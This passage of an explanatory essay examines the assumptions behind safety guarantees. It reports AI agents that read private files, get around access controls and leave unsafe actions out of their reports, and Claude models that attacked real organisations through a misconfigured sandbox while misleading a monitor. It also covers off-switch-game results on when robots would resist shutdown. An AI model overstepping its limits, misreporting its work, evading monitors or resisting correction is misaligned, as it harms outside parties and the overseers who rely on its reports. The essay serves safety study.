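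People also disagreed about what a good recovery is. When two of them rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, which seems plausible, though careless ratings would also produce low agreement. A guarantee that someone can repair the damage would have to specify who decides whether the repair is good enough.

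In one BackBench task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access to the file and posts it in the right channel. This is probably the best it can do, but anyone who has read the spreadsheet still knows what was in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible. They also assume that something has already detected the harm, which may be harder than repairing it.

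### Ordinary errors and unsafe responses

Many tests of software agents assume that the file exists, the web page loads and the task has a solution. Passing such a test doesn't show what an agent does when one of these assumptions is false, so the agent may look safe only because nothing went wrong.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a dataset, and inserted an everyday error, such as a missing file or a web page that returned a 404 ("not found") message. Nobody was attacking the agents. The researchers then looked for "meltdowns", unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to the error, such as reading private files, getting around access controls or emailing strangers for help.

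Agents showed at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), and those runs had two on average. In one run, an agent asked for a dataset that didn't exist, received an ordinary web page instead, and analysed the page's code as if it were the data. It then reported meaningless findings as a success.

An agent's actions can also have consequences beyond the computer. During a trial run, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected every text file from the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

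Agents left about half of the medium and severe behaviours out of their final reports. Some of these were only plans or failed attempts, but agents still didn't report 41% of the behaviours they carried out successfully. This undermines any safety argument that relies on repair, since a user who trusts the report won't know there is anything to fix.

Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of "thinking effort" and found meltdowns at every level, with no reduction at the higher ones. Five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more common in larger and newer OpenAI models, perhaps because those models are better at finding ways around an obstacle. There is less evidence for other companies' models.

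Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer still. An operator could stop any agent that takes unusually many steps, but a preliminary analysis found that this would also prevent much useful work.

### How reliable the meltdown figures are

Jha and colleagues also gave agents the same tasks without the errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, they found two behaviours of low severity, one of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 when errors occurred. Runs with errors were longer, but that alone can't explain a roughly 160-fold difference.

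A language model graded the runs, using categories that human experts had reviewed. The error-free runs show that this grader rarely mistakes routine work for a meltdown. They provide less evidence about borderline cases, such as an agent that looks for a missing file in a neighbouring folder, because an agent that finds its file has no reason to search. The sample also excludes error-free runs in which the agent failed.

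After revising the grading instructions, experts agreed with the grader on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%. They checked only behaviours the grader had already found, so these figures don't show how many it missed. A second language model reviewed 150 of the meltdown runs and agreed in 82% of them that a meltdown had occurred. If it was right in every disputed case, the overall meltdown rate would fall from 65% to about 53%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between runs with errors and runs without them.

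The rate also depends on which errors the researchers chose. In 72 runs with a missing file, GPT-5 produced 53 cases of reading files outside the task. In 72 runs with a missing software component, it produced only six medium or severe behaviours of any kind. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they tested few kinds of error, and never several at once. That is reasonable for the range of things that can go wrong, but the rate of meltdowns in everyday use could be below 65%, because most everyday tasks may run into no error.

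### Tests that were safe only in a sealed sandbox

In 2026 AI developers discovered that some of their safety tests had depended on a false assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a computer set up for the purpose. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

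Anthropic runs such tests without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wants to measure everything a model can do. It wrote that running them this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a reckless model can harm only the simulation. Once the sandbox was open, the safety of people outside it depended on the model's judgement, and the prompt had given the model false information.

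The incidents also caused harm that nobody could fully undo. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, which removed it within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had run it, and the model had used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The configuration error was still the immediate cause, but the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

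The revised explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the run one at a time, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

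Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers re-ran it.

The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That error rate alone would have given little warning. It could be considered excellent if safety is judged by average behaviour, but not if a single run can harm an outside company.

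This kind of behaviour can also occur without a false statement about the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access during its own hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Mistakes in the prompt made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged the models to break them. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a volunteer who maintained one of the targeted projects refused a malicious change.

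### Checking the sandbox and training models to stop

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Testers who use its unreleased models without the usual filters must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and should confirm that each task has a solution. This checks the certificate's condition A instead of assuming it, much as NASA monitored the X-59's stability margins in flight.

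Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false and may mislead the model.

Further layers help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the first. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews a model's actions and written reasoning afterwards, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real had misled it too. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

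Developers can also train models to accept failure. Anthropic deliberately makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it gives up without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

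Anthropic then built a simulated hacking test that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real system.

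## Guarantees that assume honest users

Many safety guarantees do not account for people who cause trouble on purpose. They may assume that users do not search for failures, that the people who rate a system's answers report their true preferences, or that a supervisor's corrections are sound. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

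An average-case guarantee limits how often a system fails on the inputs it usually receives, while a worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, however rare.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests, at random. Someone who makes ten ordinary requests has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%, of getting at least one, and will get ten on average. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the chance for 10,000 attempts falls to about 10%. But anyone who can automate a million attempts still has a 99.995% chance.

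Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts, while a developer who notices the attempts can close the account. Any limit on the number of attempts therefore belongs in the certificate's condition A. A statistical bound like the one on the driverless car's crash rate does not cover a deliberate search for failures either, because the person searching chooses inputs that do not resemble the tests.

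### Randomized smoothing

Image classifiers have a well-studied version of this problem. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Classifiers trained to resist known attacks mostly failed against stronger ones, so researchers looked for worst-case guarantees.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an exact guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of copies that get the leading answer, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than

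R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" for 99% of the copies and "dog" for the other 1%, R is about 1.16.

The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around the original picture with the cloud around the altered one. The clouds overlap, so a small alteration can change only some of the votes. In the worst case, an alteration of size 1 reduces the share for "cat" from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. At size 1.16, the share can fall to 50%, and the answer could change.

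Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large because of sampling error, so among 10,000 pictures we should expect up to about ten radii to be wrong. If the vote is too close, the method abstains, and an attacker may be able to force it to do so.

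### Changes outside the certified distance

R measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to full brightness, or to change 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture, it changes each by less than one level.

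Other changes that people barely notice can be far larger by this measure. If moving a photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes each value by 10 levels, the distance is about 15, while the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues reported ImageNet results was 3.

The certificate does not cover changes larger than R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any such change, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its answer, so the vote shares are not enough to determine whether the real classifier would. The method therefore replaces the assumption that users are honest with the assumption that dishonest users make only small changes, with size measured in one particular way.

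### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly classified 49% of ImageNet pictures with a certificate of that size. For a radius of 3, the figure was 12%. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44% between the two classifiers.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, higher than the methods it was compared with, and up to 72.3% on unaltered pictures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models, which can remove noise from pictures, still lead on ImageNet. The paper's own method does somewhat worse but runs 9 to 12 times faster. Progress has been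 steady, but most pictures still have no certificate at a moderate radius.

*CluCERT* (2025) also extends smoothing to language models, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends it to inputs that combine several kinds of data. Text needs its own measure of distance, such as the number of words replaced. A certificate based on that measure would not cover a user who rewrites the whole request.

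Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows how much an input can change before the answer changes, but not whether the answer is right. A picture that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for the wrong answer, and a classifier that gives every picture the same label would have a certificate for every picture. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers who see them, so developers should show them only to people they trust.

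*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that this kind of robustness is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and that certification can end the contest between new attacks and new defences. Certificates can also be too cautious. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), classifiers withstood simulated attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than their certificates guaranteed, though part of the gap arises because the two figures count different cases. A classifier that fails on invisible changes is unsafe against attackers, but one that withstands them may still be unsafe against people who can change whatever they like.

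### People who misreport their preferences

Users can also influence a system during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers. A program uses their choices to estimate how much they value each kind of answer, and developers then train the model to favour the answers with the highest estimated value. The method usually assumes that labellers choose honestly.

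Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are labellers for a chatbot that can give long or short answers. Ana values long answers at +1 and short ones at −1, while Ben and Chloe have the opposite values. If the developer adds up the estimated values, the chatbot will give short answers when all three report honestly, but Ana can switch it to long answers by exaggerating her preference.

| Rule | Ana's report for long answers | Combined score for long answers | Result | True value to Ana | True total value |
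|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1 | −1 | Short | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | +3 | +1 | Long | +1 | −1 |
| Median | +3 | −1 | Short | −1 | +1 |

Ana never has to state a number, because the usual statistical model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses. Given her true values, the model predicts that she will pick the long answer 88% of the time. If she picks it 99.8% of the time, the model's estimate of how much she cares is three times as high.

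*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences reward this kind of misreporting. In one example, a labeller pretends to dislike a feature that only the other labeller cares about, which raises the outcome's value to the dishonest labeller from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one labeller can claim to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, gaining very little while destroying nearly all the value for everyone else.

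*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness in ordinary preference learning. When labellers differ in ways the data doesn't record, training works like a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points. Voters can help their favourite candidate by ranking a strong rival last.

These results describe what a labeller could gain by misreporting but don't measure how many labellers try it. Someone paid a few cents per comparison may not care what the chatbot does later. Users who give feedback on a product they rely on, or groups that want it to favour their views, have more reason to misreport. Even honest feedback can mislead developers if the system has already changed what people believe.

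### The price of preventing misreporting

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. This limit is a third for three labellers and 1% for a hundred, however much data the developer collects.

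The proof relies on a 1970s theorem about voting. With three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule that does not use chance must either always follow one fixed voter's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose the rule always follows the preferences of Ana, who values option P at 1 and option Q at 0.99. Ben and Chloe value P at 0 and Q at 1. The rule picks P, for a total value of 1, although Q would give 2.99. If the rule instead chooses between two fixed options, everyone may dislike both. Choosing among such rules at random does not improve the worst case.

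Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently. They estimate how much each labeller values each feature, and use the median instead of the sum. Exaggeration then doesn't help Ana, because the median of +3, −1 and −1 is still −1. But the median ignores real differences in how strongly labellers feel. If Ana truly valued long answers at +5, long answers would have the highest total, +3, but the median would still select short answers, which total −3.

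This loss shrinks as the number of labellers grows, if the labellers are a random sample of the population the system serves. Because the developer estimates preferences from limited data, a labeller may still gain a little by misreporting. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeller roughly halves the maximum gain. The guarantee also assumes that a labeller's total value is a weighted sum of features, and that the comparisons cover every kind of behaviour that misreporting could produce. If longer answers are always more cautious, for example, the developer cannot adjust length and caution independently, and the proof no longer applies.

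Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes honesty their best choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that can encourage truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategyproof rules that include random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome. Most systems have no such protection yet. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that even methods that adjust each worker's weight largely assume truthful reports.

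### The off-switch game

The proofs about learning from mentors assume that an agent follows the advice it gets. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to accept correction. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, the robot wants to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0.

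In Neth's version, a robot named Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance Alice approves, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is better because Alice rejects exactly the bookings that would harm her.

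Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a confident robot, but the advantage is smaller. For example, if the robot believes the value of booking is between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

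### Humans who make mistakes

The advantage of asking the human depends on how often the human is right. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) supposes that Alice is equally likely to answer wrongly whatever is at stake. The table shows how much more Rob expects to gain from asking than from booking at once. Where the number is negative, Rob books without asking.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Uncertain Rob (−40 to 60) | Confident Rob (−10 to 90) |
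|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| 1% | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| 5% | +6.7 | −1.6 |
| 30% | +0.2 | −11.8 |
| 40% | −2.4 | −15.9 |

Uncertain Rob keeps asking Alice until she is wrong about 31% of the time, whereas confident Rob stops asking at about 1.2%. If she is wrong 2% of the time, a rejection still leaves a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. The booking is then worth about 2.8 on average, so confident Rob would overrule her.

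Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people rarely make expensive mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The incentive is positive only if the robot is uncertain enough and the human's choices depend enough on what is good for the human.

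Sometimes the robot should not defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that follows every order literally. Working out what people want is less effective if the robot's model of them is wrong, so the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience.

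The robot's uncertainty has to match the information it has, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot that is uncertain about everything cannot tell which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this difficulty grows with the number of available actions.

### Wrong models and private information

An off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, but the same mistake can remove the robot's reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose reward formula has a 10% chance of containing a plus sign where it should have a minus. The error matters half the time, when it makes the robot count a loss of 50 points as a large gain and ignore an order to shut down. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no run can earn more than 2 points,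 the robot does harm on average whatever orders the human gives.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can average +0.9. This also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, verified shutdown module rather than on getting the robot's entire model of human values right.

The original game also assumes the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI system with private information may have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. In its example, only the human knows which version of an operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version a file-deletion program is compatible with. The four combinations are equally likely.

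| Operating system | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, leads the AI to defer less.

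The game was meant to make robots safe without requiring designers to specify human values correctly. Neth objects that if people sometimes lie, deceive themselves or are misheard, whether the robot defers depends on its prior beliefs about their values, which may be just as hard to specify. Strategic labellers make this worse because they give a robot good reason to discount what people tell it. Neth adds that some plausible decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcome, can lead an agent to avoid information altogether.

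Later work partly supports the original idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty alone is not sufficient. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of objectives that guarantee an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of the game with private information. The guarantee holds only if developers give the agent those objectives.

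Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that their result may not hold if the robot can learn about human values from other sources, because it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this among the conditions that can undo the result. It also discusses Paul Christiano's argument that willingness to accept correction may itself be self-correcting, so that a system that starts with roughly the right attitude would move towards a better one. It reports that no result yet shows whether this is true.

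## Fallback modes and human rescue

A robot that accepts correction still needs someone to correct it and something safe to do until that person answers. Many safety arguments therefore rely on a fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. A driverless car can pull over, a software agent can ask its user, and a stock exchange can halt trading. If the system fails safely, the developer doesn't have to prove that it always works.

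A fallback mode makes a guarantee much easier to reach. Suppose a driverless car cannot continue on one trip in 1,000, and its fallback fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one trip in a million. But if whatever confused the car also makes the fallback fail half the time, both happen on one trip in 2,000. The certificate must therefore be based on the chance that the fallback fails when the car is already in trouble, which a test in easy conditions does not measure.

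The certificate's condition A must therefore include two assumptions that are easy to overlook. The fallback must be safe where and when the system uses it, and if the fallback depends on people, the calls for help must not all come at once.

### Pulling over and stopping

A "minimal risk condition" is the state that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if remote staff don't respond, a truck will make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This is usually sensible, but it depends on what is around or under the vehicle.

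On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The safest response was to stay still, but that depended on detecting the woman underneath the car, which the perception system had already failed to do.

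In its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that such a collision happens less than once in 10 million miles, a developer would need about 30 million miles without one. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars, but California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

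Staying still can also be unsafe. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. If a car stops in a traffic lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not stop there, Smith would arguably put it in a lower category of automation, in which a person in the driving seat must be ready to take over.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

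The robotaxi company Waymo employs remote helpers who respond to its cars' requests for advice but do not steer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars. One helper for about every 43 cars is enough if few cars request advice at the same time.

The average number of busy helpers is the number of cars times the questions each car asks per minute times the minutes each question takes. If each car in an imaginary fleet of 500 asks one question every two hours, and each question takes a minute, the fleet keeps about 4 helpers busy on average. If the cars ask independently, 15 helpers would be enough 99.999% of the time. But if something makes every car ask every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 helpers.

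The table shows what would happen with 70 helpers if, in the busy cases, each car drove for four minutes between questions. It leaves out random bunching, which would lengthen the waits.

| Imaginary fleet | Helpers needed | Average wait with 70 helpers | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cars, one question every two hours | 4 | None | 0 |
| 500 cars, four minutes between questions, one-minute answers | 100 | 2 minutes | 150 |
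| 500 cars, four minutes between questions, two-minute answers | 167 | 8 minutes | 290 |
| 250 cars, four minutes between questions, one-minute answers | 50 | None | 0 |

If stalled cars make a junction harder to assess, so that staff take twice as long to answer each car's question, the wait roughly quadruples. Taking half the cars off the road before a queue forms prevents the queue. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days would see neither effect, because the cars' questions are largely unrelated on those days.

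### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes also ask a human helper to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

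Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

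Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual volume. Helpers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve them in the other cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that many things besides dark signals can cause a two-minute stop, including congestion and erratic drivers. The figure of 1,593 therefore overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

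But a stalled car can also stop others by causing congestion, and Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If each stalled car caused more than one further stall, the error gain would be above 1. Estimating the gain would require the time and place of each stop, which Waymo has given to the state but not to the city.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

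Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to get off the streets. SFMTA accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. It also believes that many incidents went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work.

One car blocked traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through. There is no evidence that this prolonged the blackout, but in a worse case, stalled cars could delay repairs to the failure that stalled them.

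### Criticism and changes

Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off from the mobile network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later blamed slow answers instead. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, but a car that is connected and stuck in a queue may never trigger that fallback. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* adds that this fallback depends on the car being able to pull over without a helper's guidance.

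Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software fault in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cancelling rides during a blackout strands people, but it is the better way to limit the backlog of requests for human help, because a company can remove cars from the road faster than it can train helpers.

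Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, rejected the idea that the blackout was a rare "edge case", because California often loses power. She called for regulation of remote assistance in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The city's records suggest that Waymo had some warning. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

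Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. A company manager told the March hearing that staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Marking the region is probably the best remedy for blackouts, because it removes the requests instead of adding people to answer them. It also removes a human check, so safety at those junctions depends more on the driving software.

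The remedy does little in an emergency that nobody planned for. Koopman's example is an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. If all 829 cars needed help in the same minute, 70 helpers would have to handle about 12 cars each. Outsiders can't work out how many helpers Waymo would need, because none of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often their cars request help.

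California's new rules let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. They also set standards for remote staff, Sierra Daily News reported. But an order to leave can't free a car stuck in gridlock. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them in joint exercises with the city. These exercises would at least show whether help is available when many cars need it.

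### When the helper is wrong or too slow

Real helpers, unlike the mentor in the learning proofs, may answer too late, and they can also be wrong. Companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet Markey's office cites a federal investigation's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information.

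Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback for MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It used only one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it with a procedure they already knew.

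A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had tested its assumption. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced the movement MCAS would cause, but not the sensor fault behind it. In a real aircraft, that fault could also make the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. The crews who died therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one. As in San Francisco, the same event made human help necessary and harder to give.

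The US aviation regulator approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots are still the fallback, but the certification now depends much less on assumptions about how quickly they react.

### Crash rates and the freeway order

Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers on average. Waymo reports that in 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020).

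An independent study of earlier data produced broadly similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction in all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

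These results are strong, but they measure crashes per mile, so they leave out harms such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a robotaxi is in the way. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on an ordinary day and still add a new danger in a citywide emergency.

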